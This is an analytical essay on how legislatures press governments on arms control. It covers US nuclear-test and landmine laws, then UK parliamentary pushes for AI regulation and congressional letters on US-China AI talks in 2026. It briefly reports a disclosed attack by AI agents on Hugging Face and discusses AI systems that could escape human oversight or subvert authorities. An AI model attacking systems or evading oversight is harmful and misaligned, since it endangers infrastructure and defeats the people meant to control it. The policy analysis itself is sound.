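| Letter | Tells both governments what members would accept | No |
| Resolution | Puts a majority on record | No, unless it becomes law and imposes a duty |
| Hearing | Makes officials defend their position in public | No, though a committee can subpoena witnesses |
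| Reporting duty | Requires the executive to inform Congress by a set date | Yes, but it controls only the report |
| Funding condition | Stops spending on an activity until a condition is met | Yes, though presidents dispute limits on diplomacy itself |
| Statutory deadline | Changes the law on a set date unless something else happens first | Yes |
| Trade or export control | Withholds goods, technology or market access | Yes, unless the law allows a waiver |
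| Refusal to ratify | Keeps the United States out of a treaty | Yes, for that treaty |

Members can use the first three methods whenever they like. The next four have to become law, so members often attach them to large spending or defence bills. Even a letter can matter if a foreign government takes it as a forecast of how the Senate will vote.

Presidents generally accept that they can't spend money on a weapon if Congress forbids it, but they resist conditions on whom they may talk to. In 2011 Congress barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China. The office met Chinese officials anyway, because Justice Department lawyers had advised that Congress could not take over the president's power to conduct diplomacy. Congress's auditors concluded that the office had broken the law, but the meetings had already taken place.

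Trade conditions can lead to the outcome in the third row of the worked example. In 1974 Congress denied normal trade terms to the Soviet Union unless it let its citizens emigrate freely. The Soviet government rejected the condition and abandoned the trade agreement it had signed with the United States in 1972.

### Agreements that avoid the two-thirds vote

US presidents make most international agreements without seeking the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. They can ask both chambers to approve a deal by simple majority, sign one that rests on powers they already have, or make a political commitment with no legal force. President Richard Nixon used the first method in 1972 for an agreement that limited American and Soviet missile launchers for five years. The Senate approved it 88 to 2 and the House 329 to 7 (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018, *The Ratification Premium*). Presidents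 can't always act without Congress, though. Under a 1961 law, only a treaty or an act of Congress can commit the United States to limit its armaments, and no executive agreement can provide money that Congress has not approved.

A president who bypasses the Senate enlarges the American win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home. This makes agreement easier, but senators lose influence over the terms, and negotiators can no longer cite Senate opposition as a reason to refuse a concession. The deal also becomes easier to abandon. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment rather than a treaty, and Donald Trump left it in 2018. Even treaties offer limited protection, since George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate.

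British ministers can ratify a treaty without winning a vote, as long as neither House objects within 21 sitting days. If only the Lords object, ministers can still go ahead after explaining why. Neither House can amend the text, ministers can skip the procedure in exceptional cases, and it doesn't cover non-binding agreements. In the system's first 15 years, the Commons never used its power to block a treaty. Parliament has more influence when a treaty requires a change in British law, because it must then pass a bill. A prime minister with a disciplined majority therefore has a large win-set, meaning a wide range of deals that Parliament would accept. They can usually deliver what they promise, but would struggle to convince a foreign government that Parliament would reject a deal.

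### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg launched a campaign for a joint freeze by the United States and the Soviet Union on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Perhaps a million people joined a march in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that voted on it. In May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, after adding amendments that weakened it. The Senate set its own version aside in October.

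The freeze resolution called for negotiations but did not stop funding for any weapon. Within three weeks of passing it, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile. At least 80 members must have voted for both, so supporting the freeze evidently did not commit them to much.

President Ronald Reagan never adopted the freeze. But Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, argues that the campaign led his administration to open talks with the Soviet Union earlier and speed up work on its own proposals. The administration had wanted to modernise its nuclear weapons first. The talks on long-range weapons opened in June 1982, nearly a year before the House passed its resolution, so the protests and the threat of further votes probably mattered more than the resolution.

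Historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, a statistical analysis of American decisions during the Cold War, Knopf (1998) found that protest was a significant source of decisions to seek strategic arms talks. This is better evidence than a single case, although a frightening period can produce both protests and a president's wish to negotiate. Other historians put more weight on Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons and on Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in Moscow in 1985. These explanations are partly compatible, since Knopf thinks the campaign may have drawn out Reagan's anti-nuclear side. He also found that protesters had little influence on the terms once serious negotiations began, though they could help again at ratification.

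The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) makes a different criticism, that disarmament campaigns put far more pressure on democracies than on dictatorships. Soviet authorities did harass and jail members of an independent peace group in the 1980s. If only one government's voters demand a deal, its negotiator may concede too much. The freeze campaign partly answered this criticism by asking both countries to stop together.

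### The ban on nuclear testing

The campaign against nuclear tests got further because Congress passed a binding law. Gorbachev had announced a year-long halt in October 1991, and his successor, Boris Yeltsin, kept it and asked the United States to stop testing too. France stopped testing in the spring of 1992. American campaigners used this opening to lobby for a moratorium, and the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, recorded how each member voted so that its supporters could judge them.

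In June 1992 the House voted 237 to 167 for a one-year halt to nuclear weapons testing, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*. The Senate's version came from the Republican Mark Hatfield and the Democrats James Exon and George Mitchell, and had 52 co-sponsors by July, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. The Senate passed it 68 to 26 in August.

The sponsors attached their amendment to a $22 billion spending bill for energy and water projects. Defence Secretary Dick Cheney called the amendment "irresponsible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. But the bill also paid for a giant particle accelerator in Texas, President George H. W. Bush's home state, and an election was a month away. Bush signed the bill on 2 October, "very reluctantly" in the words of the Arms Control Association's *The Decision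 to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019).

The amendment combined a funding condition with deadlines. For nine months the government could not spend money on any test. After that it could carry out up to 15 tests, mainly to check that existing weapons were safe and reliable. From 30 September 1996 it could not test at all unless another country did. Congress also told the president to seek a worldwide ban by that date.

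Before there was a final deadline, officials who disliked a test ban could let the talks fail and go on testing. The deadline meant American tests would end even without an agreement, so those officials now had a reason to want other countries to stop too. But the United States had also promised to give up something it might have traded for concessions. The exception for foreign tests kept some of that leverage.

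In July 1993 President Bill Clinton extended the halt on nuclear tests by 15 months, although the law allowed him to resume some tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Adds 15 Months to Ban on Nuclear Tests*. Negotiations on a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty began in January 1994, and governments began signing it on 24 September 1996, six days before the law's deadline for ending tests. That summer, Senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid had tried to relax the deadline. The White House replied, in a letter in the Congressional Record, that doing so carried "a genuine risk of delaying or derailing" the talks, and the attempt failed.

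On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. Only 7% of voting Republicans supported it. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect small secret tests, and thought the United States might one day need to test its ageing weapons. Bower (2008) records that observers considered the vote the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency. The 68 senators who backed the 1992 amendment would have been enough to approve a treaty, but Republicans had since won control of the Senate. The 1992 majority started a negotiation but could not guarantee that a later Senate would approve the result.

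Advocates and sceptics still disagree about how much the amendment achieved. In *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary* (2022), Moniz, writing as head of a group that works against nuclear dangers, says the law prompted other countries to stop testing and laid the foundation for the treaty. The first claim is too strong, because Russia and France had already stopped, France resumed tests in 1995, and China continued until July 1996. The law did stop British tests, because Britain used the American site in Nevada, and it probably helped Yeltsin to extend Russia's halt later that October. *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021) identifies pressure from non-nuclear states as a further cause. They had long demanded a test ban at conferences on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose extension the nuclear powers needed to secure in 1995.

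The halt in nuclear testing has continued even though the legal ban ended when India and Pakistan tested in 1998. Moniz wrote in 2022 that only North Korea had tested since that year.

### Landmines

Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, began by seeking a ban on exports of antipersonnel mines. The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, whose founder Bobby Muller had lost the use of his legs in the war, had shown him and other members of Congress evidence of what the mines did to civilians. In October 1992 Congress used the annual defence bill to ban exports for a year, and in 1993 the Senate voted 100 to 0 to extend the ban for three more years. The United States exported few mines by then, so the ban cost American firms little, and the armed forces could still use mines.

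The executive adopted much of this position. The United States urged other countries at the United Nations to halt their exports, and many did. In 1994 Clinton called for the eventual elimination of antipersonnel mines. But when Canada started separate negotiations on an immediate ban, his administration joined late and asked for changes, including a nine-year delay and an exception for Korea, where the American military considered mines important to the South's defence. The other governments refused, and 122 of them signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997 without the United States.

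In Putnam's terms, the military was a domestic body that could block a deal, and its minimum terms were unacceptable to the other governments. This would have ended talks between only two countries, but here the other governments could go ahead, because a country that clears its own minefields saves lives whatever the United States does. A treaty could not work this way if its members would be in danger when one major power stayed out.

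Some scholars give most of the credit for the treaty to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which stigmatised landmines. Knopf also thinks the campaign worked mainly through moral argument. Others emphasise Canada and like-minded governments, which set a short deadline and refused to let any country veto the text. Leahy's law came before the treaty and gave campaigners an early success, but it is hard to tell how many governments would have acted without it. The Senate's unanimous vote on exports was also a poor predictor of whether the United States would give up the mines themselves.

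### Why hawkish presidents pay less for ratification

Kreps and colleagues argue that a dovish president can win approval for a deal with an adversary, but has to give senators more in return than a hawk would. Most senators know less than the president about whether an adversary will keep its promises. If a hawk signs an arms treaty, they can infer that it is probably safe. A dove might want to cut weapons even if the other side cheated, so they can infer less from a dove's signature.

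A dovish president can help convince others that a treaty is safe by winning the endorsement of a senator who knows the subject and has a reputation for caution. That senator can demand something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. The endorsement is still informative when everyone knows about the deal, because such a senator would demand much more to support an unsafe treaty.

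The study compared two pairs of treaties. Congress easily approved Nixon's 1972 agreements with the Soviet Union, and the weapons he promised in return were ones he wanted anyway. Carter signed a second treaty with the Soviets in 1979 and needed the support of Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat. Nunn asked for defence spending to grow by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, rather than the 3% Carter had proposed. Carter agreed to about 4% in December, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month and he withdrew the treaty.

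The US Senate unanimously approved George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia. It approved Barack Obama's similar New START treaty by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, after he promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear arsenal.

Four treaties are too few to establish a general rule, and the presidents faced different conditions. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, for example, which gave senators a new reason to distrust a deal. Among arms treaties since 1945, Republican presidents won larger majorities, but ratification rates did not differ significantly between presidents of the two parties.

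The concessions a president makes to win votes for a treaty can also undo part of what it achieves, since new weapons in one category offset cuts in another. Kreps and colleagues add that few interest groups lobby directly on arms control. Industries that stand to gain or lose from an agreement, such as one on trade, do lobby Congress and supply it with information. The president then has a smaller information advantage over Congress and more people to win over with concessions.

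## How the UK Parliament pressed its government for AI rules

Labour won the 2024 general election promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill to do this, although MPs and peers had pressed for one in debates, amendments and committee reports. They made more progress on foreign policy. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has promised to seek an international agreement on AI safety in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies.

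### A promise without a bill

In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a Labour supporter of ControlAI's campaign blamed "competing priorities" for the delay to the AI bill, which had still not appeared more than a year after the election. The writer wanted the bill to outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence and make the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, the regulator.

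On 17 November 2025 a minister declined to give the House of Lords a date for an AI bill, saying "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). Two weeks later Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, answered a written question about superintelligence. He acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" but accepted that the government must take the possibility seriously (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

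On 8 January 2026, in one of the two Lords debates that ControlAI's campaign helped bring about, a peer demanded that the government publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development on British soil, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it (transcript in Parallel Parliament, 2026). All three demands went well beyond the manifesto, which had promised to regulate powerful AI but made no promise to stop it.

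### The shutdown amendments

A backbencher who can't get time for a new bill can try to amend one that the government already wants to pass. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill tightens security rules for services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres. On 18 March Alex Sobel and his co-sponsors tabled new clause 12 (NC12), which would have let the Secretary of State order a data centre or AI system to shut down in an "AI security or operational emergency". NC12 would also have required the government to report on what might cause such an emergency and to consider superintelligence in that report. lgonza and a co-author describe the term "emergency" as covering a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale. A minister could therefore have used the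 power against an ordinary but badly compromised system without deciding whether superintelligence was possible.

The bill evidently left the Commons without this power, because peers were trying to add it in September. Meanwhile, requests for a general AI law made little progress. On 4 June the Conservative peer Lord Holmes called for a cross-sector AI bill "now" in a Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents, a minister answered another Lords question about AI legislation by citing AISI's work and a forthcoming "regulation for growth Bill" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

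In early September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled a new shutdown amendment to the cyber bill. He argued that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power" to order an emergency shutdown. According to Mondaq (2026), the Lords proposals could also have covered closing premises.

The Cabinet Office rejected the call for a "kill switch" on Friday 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports its argument that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. A spokesperson added that companies were responsible for making their products safe, and that the government preferred a "long-term, science-led approach". Officials were open to narrower measures if they were proportionate.

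These reasons are stronger against a ban than against an emergency power. Peers wanted ministers to be able to act when a system was already causing a disaster in Britain, and did not claim that a British order could stop development abroad. The government could have made the stronger objection that much of the AI Britain uses runs in other countries, so an order might miss the dangerous system or cut off hospitals and companies that depend on the same provider. That would be a reason to draft the power carefully and prepare backups, but hardly a reason to reject it.

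### Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

On 8 September, Sobel introduced his own bill, drafted by ControlAI, under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems and create criminal offences, with penalties that could include large fines or imprisonment. Sobel warned of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and told MPs, "we need to take back control", borrowing the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

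The bill defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" as they do their jobs. It sets no computing threshold, so a developer could not escape the ban by training a dangerous system more efficiently, and a very large model that posed no such threat would be legal.

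The definition in NC12 was narrower. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it covered systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system had to be capable of all three, whereas under Sobel's bill any one verb in the list is enough and the system need not act autonomously. Sobel's bill might therefore cover a hacking tool that follows its owner's orders but can disable a police force's computers. Covering such tools makes some sense, because a government that has lost control of its police computers is no safer if a human gave the order. But existing models can help with serious cyberattacks, so a court might find that the ban covers systems that few people would call superintelligent.

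A definition based on what a system can do also has a timing problem. Nobody can test a system before it exists, and if the bill's supporters are right about the danger, testing a finished one would be too late. The bill would therefore also require the government to monitor "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that could contribute materially to building a superintelligence, and restrict their use. In practice, these controls might matter more than the ban itself, but they are harder to apply because ordinary AI depends on largely the same chips and research methods.

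Finally, the bill would require the government to seek an international agreement on a global ban. Baroness Berger told Ahmed that Britain is "completely reliant" on American and Chinese models. If so, a ban in Britain alone would leave most of the danger in place. The 1992 American law on nuclear tests combined a similar duty with a date for American tests to stop. Sobel's bill would ban something nobody in Britain has yet built, so it would give other governments less reason to respond than the American law did.

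The government refused to support the bill the same day, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were considering narrower action on national security risks. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to back the bill and use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's earlier statement, which asked only for binding regulation and which 93 members of the two Houses had signed by May. If most of the 70 had also signed that statement, up to three-quarters of the 93 were willing to support a ban.

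The bill's second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, was due on Friday 13 November. There seem to be no press reports of a debate or vote that day, and the House probably never reached it. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule come behind other private members' bills on Fridays, and an objection from one MP is enough to stop a bill that has run out of time. There is also some indirect evidence. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, was still describing a debate led by a Plaid Cymru MP as the first on the subject on 18 November. (That debate's own date is unclear, because Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had announced it for the evening of 26 October.)

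### Two committees ask for a law

Select committees have more standing with ministers than campaign groups because their members come from several parties and take evidence before they report. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, questioned Narayan in February. Sir Desmond Swayne, who co-sponsored NC12 three weeks later, was at the session, according to the committee's transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). In September the committee called for a comprehensive AI law with stronger independent oversight and duties proportionate to each system's risks. The government's reply on 20 November emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Those regulators deal mainly with how organisations use AI in a particular field,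 such as finance or data protection. Human rights are often at stake in those uses, but a dangerous model can exist before anyone uses it in those fields.

In October Narayan, by then a member of the cabinet, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Ministers were looking at how organisations might report serious AI incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on AI developers. The reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as an energy company, and not to the company whose model caused it.

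The Commons business committee had finished taking evidence on 8 July, in a session chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne with three ministers, including Narayan (Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026)). In November it published *Guardrails for Growth*, which calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. SCL, an association for technology lawyers, summarises the ten gaps the committee found in British safeguards. Developers had assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company set its own safety threshold and decided for itself whether its models met it.

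The committee wants a new regulator that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, block a release and suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. Unlike the writer in LabourList, the committee would keep AISI and the regulator separate. AISI depends on companies' cooperation, which can fail. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had made its Claude Mythos 5.1 model available only to vetted American organisations and not to AISI. By October AISI was again getting early access to major American models, but the companies could withdraw it.

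The committee also argued that AI rules would be good for business. It calculated from OECD estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that smaller firms would adopt AI sooner if they trusted it. That is a sensible way to approach a government committed to growth, although the £400 billion is an estimate of what AI might add, not what regulation would add.

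The committee gave the government three months to publish its aims for the G20, with named ministers and milestones, and asked it to assess options for an international convention or treaty. It also said that seeking an international agreement must not delay domestic safeguards.

### Burnham's evidence to the Liaison Committee

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, whose members chair the other Commons select committees. He warned that the world was near a tipping point at which AI could improve itself with little or no human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails he wants other countries to adopt:

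- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, in science and medicine for instance, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He hopes to include them in a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 leaders' summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered other countries AISI's expertise. AISI is to publish proposed standards before a G20 meeting in Miami, which *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) dates to 14–15 December. According to Inc. Russia, the standards will be voluntary.

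When the committee asked about an AI bill, Burnham said that common international principles should come first. He gave no timetable. He acknowledged that the cyber bill doesn't fully deal with AI, but the only change his office announced to it was a commitment to review whether its rules should cover government services.

### What the government has conceded and still refuses

The table compares the business committee's ten gaps with what the government had offered by 30 November.

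| Gap found by the committee | Government's offer |
|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk thresholds | Nothing specific |
| Legal power to access models | Voluntary access for AISI |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Accepted as a principle, with AISI's help |
| Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Human control as a principle, with voluntary standards to follow |
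| Mandatory safety assessments before release | Nothing specific |
| Mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses | Prompt reporting as a principle; a legal duty "looked at" |
| Powers to restrict or halt unsafe systems | Emergency shutdown power refused |
| Safeguards for models whose release cannot be reversed | Nothing specific |
| Liability and redress | Nothing specific |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Nothing specific |

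The government has accepted several principles but no new duty on AI developers. Burnham has partly met the first of the peer's three January demands by saying publicly that AI could escape human control, though he did not mention extinction. He has refused the second, a ban on superintelligence in Britain. On the third, he has agreed to champion an international agreement, but not one that prohibits anything.

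The argument for seeking international principles first is reasonable. Britain is a small market, and a developer faced with strict British rules could release its models elsewhere. Common rules would also be cheaper for companies to follow. But the G20 works by consensus, and Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. If Britain waits for the compact before legislating, Trump can hold up its law by refusing to agree. A British law could also strengthen Burnham's case abroad, since he could point to rules already working at home.

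Parliament also has little influence over the compact's terms. G20 leaders usually issue political declarations, which Parliament does not ratify, so MPs can't credibly threaten to reject a weak one. This gives Burnham a very wide win-set, the range of deals he could accept without being blocked at home.

### Why Burnham's position changed

On 28 November, two days before he gave evidence, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. AISI's letter to him is dated 29 November. The previous week, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to take some services offline. Tom Ough, in an UnHerd commentary quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, credits the attack and the letter with getting Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

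They can't explain the G20 plan, which came before them. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reported on 23 September that Burnham had used his first UN speech to push for global AI rules through the G20. Sobel had asked for AI safety to be part of the presidency soon after Burnham took office, and the 70 parliamentarians repeated the request less than two weeks before the speech. The timing suggests that Parliament may have influenced the plan, but so may other events. In the same fortnight, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for slower development. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, also wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD calling for a treaty.

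Parliamentary pressure alone had achieved little before then. Between the ministers' answers to the Lords in November 2025 and July 2026, ControlAI's list of supporters grew from about 90 to more than 125 and peers held at least three debates, but the government offered no AI bill. The change of prime minister made a difference, since Burnham gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table by the end of July, before the September warnings. But the Financial Times judged that AI was "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he told the Liaison Committee that it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since he took office.

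The AISI letter probably had the most effect on how Burnham described the danger. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) told him that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that there is no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques will work on more capable ones. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems check them. Much of the letter's evidence comes from the companies' own measurements, and de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" and that shortages of computing power and data could slow progress. A prime minister can more easily repeat a warning from government scientists than one from a campaign group. But his office asked AISI to publish the letter on the afternoon he gave evidence, so he may have used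 it to justify what he had already decided to say.

The DWP attack best explains the domestic measures, including an urgent investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. It is weak evidence for the larger warning about loss of control, because criminals or a foreign state could have used AI as an ordinary tool. Burnham inferred from the attack's speed and nature that it was "enabled using AI tools", as the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported, but investigators had not identified the attackers. The attack still made AI risks hard to ignore. Burnham said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

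Most likely, the summer's incidents and the September warnings made Burnham take AI seriously, and parliamentarians already had a plan for using the G20 presidency when he did. The November events then made him more urgent and specific. Nothing public shows how he reached the decision, so Parliament's role may have been smaller than described here.

### Industry's access to ministers

Burnham could telephone Amodei and Hassabis before giving evidence, and ministers had been meeting AI companies for years. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with industry and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology alone, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone outside industry had 28 in total. The department's overall totals leave about 36 non-industry meetings, so the two counts must use different definitions.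 Twelve AI organisations also hired outside lobbying firms, and Meta and Amazon hired three each.

Comparing 530 meetings with one exaggerates the gap because it sets a whole industry against a single campaign group. More than 50 organisations shared the 530 meetings, an average of roughly ten each. ControlAI had also chosen to focus on backbenchers, and ministers do not publish informal contacts or their advisers' meetings. The records also omit what people asked for, so a meeting about a new data centre counts the same as one opposing regulation. Amodei, for example, had just published proposals for binding rules on frontier developers and is unlikely to have lobbied Burnham to leave AI unregulated.

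## How Congress pressed the White House over AI talks with China

Burnham had chosen to seek an international agreement on AI safety. Members of Congress who wanted such an agreement faced a president who said he did not want one, and who was about to host Xi Jinping at the White House. Between 15 and 24 September 2026, they sent at least four letters about what the administration should ask China for.

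### From Sanders's call for a treaty to the summit

On Sunday 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, Bernie Sanders said Trump should negotiate "a comprehensive treaty" with Xi to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. His model was the nuclear arms treaty that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987, Common Dreams reported. Trump said the same day that the United States was ahead of China in AI, adding, "I want to keep it that way". On Monday Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation, and vicious competition" and urged everyone to work together, but made no commitments on Beijing's behalf.

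*House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (Gold, 2026) reports that House Democrats were by then circulating a letter from Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who wanted Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules. On Tuesday Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, both Democrats, made a much narrower request. They asked Trump to get Xi to promise that humans would keep control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China’s pledge on human control* notes that a provision the two men wrote already puts this principle in American law. Xi had come close to promising this in November 2024, when he and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

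Twenty-nine House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Friday 18 September. Ami Bera, Sara Jacobs and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, led the group. The Democrats argued that the United States and China had no reliable way to warn each other about AI dangers, and asked for a standing crisis channel.

That Sunday, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents, according to the Greek site enikos.gr, citing Politico. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchange as part of wider trade consultations, which explains why the Treasury was handling AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called it the countries' first AI dialogue, though Biden's officials had discussed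 AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024.

Two days later Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected a global body to govern AI and would not stifle a technology he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution. This did not strictly contradict Bessent, because an alert channel does not limit what either country may build.

On Wednesday 23 September, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked Trump to seek a formal agreement to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and possibly to pause it in both countries. Trump in effect answered on the morning of the summit. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported him saying that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China agreed. But Xi used the meeting to urge safeguards that would keep AI under human control,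 according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The same day, the Problem Solvers Caucus, a House group with one Democratic and one Republican chair, sent the only one of the four letters with support from both parties.

The White House announced on 25 September that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) explains that the White House uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so despite its name, the dialogue covers AI generally and is not a negotiation about the systems Sanders wants to ban.

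### What the letters asked for

| Letter | Signatories | Party | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu and Markey, 15 September | 1 representative, 1 senator | Democrats | Xi's promise of human control over nuclear launches |
| Meeks, Bera and Jacobs, 18 September | 29 House members | Democrats | Shared standards and red lines; a crisis channel; limits on the spread of advanced AI to others; talks between researchers |
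| Van Hollen, 23 September | 17 senators | Democrats | A formal, verified agreement on development, testing and use; a slowdown and possibly a mutual pause |
| Problem Solvers Caucus, 24 September | Both chairs and the caucus's AI working group | Both parties | Coordination on testing and incident reporting; consequences for AI-enabled cyberattacks |

The Problem Solvers Caucus letter (2026), which had Republican support, asked for much less restraint on American developers than the senators' letter did. It called for "clear consequences" for anyone who used AI to attack American infrastructure, and said that the United States could lead on both the technology and the rules at the same time. A Republican could sign that without proposing to give up any of the country's lead. No Republican joined the senators' request for a pause, although Josh Hawley is working with one of its signatories,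 Richard Blumenthal, on a strict domestic testing bill.

Not all the senators who signed the Van Hollen letter stressed its boldest request, the pause. Maria Cantwell's announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, opens with guardrails and global standards. The senators asked Trump only to consider a pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), and gave more detail on testing, oversight and technical ways to check compliance. They also wrote that talks with Beijing should not delay stronger rules in the United States.

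Seventeen senators are a little over a third of the current Senate's Democratic caucus. Even if all 56 Democrats who will sit from January voted for a treaty, it would need at least 11 Republican votes. The letters therefore show that some Democrats want a deal on advanced AI, but not that the Senate would ratify one.

The letters may still have been useful to Trump. A president who talks to Beijing risks looking weak, but dozens of Democrats had now urged him in writing to do it. That makes it harder for them to attack him over a modest agreement, such as an alert channel. The letters also couldn't stop him from accepting one, because an alert channel doesn't need the Senate's consent.

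### Did the letters change anything?

The senators can't have prompted Bessent's proposal, because he made it three days before they wrote. The House Democrats are a more plausible influence, since they asked Bessent for a crisis channel on a Friday and he proposed something similar that Sunday. But a weekend is very little time to prepare a proposal to a foreign government. The House members also cited researchers' warnings that were front-page news, so Bessent and Congress could have been reacting to the same events.

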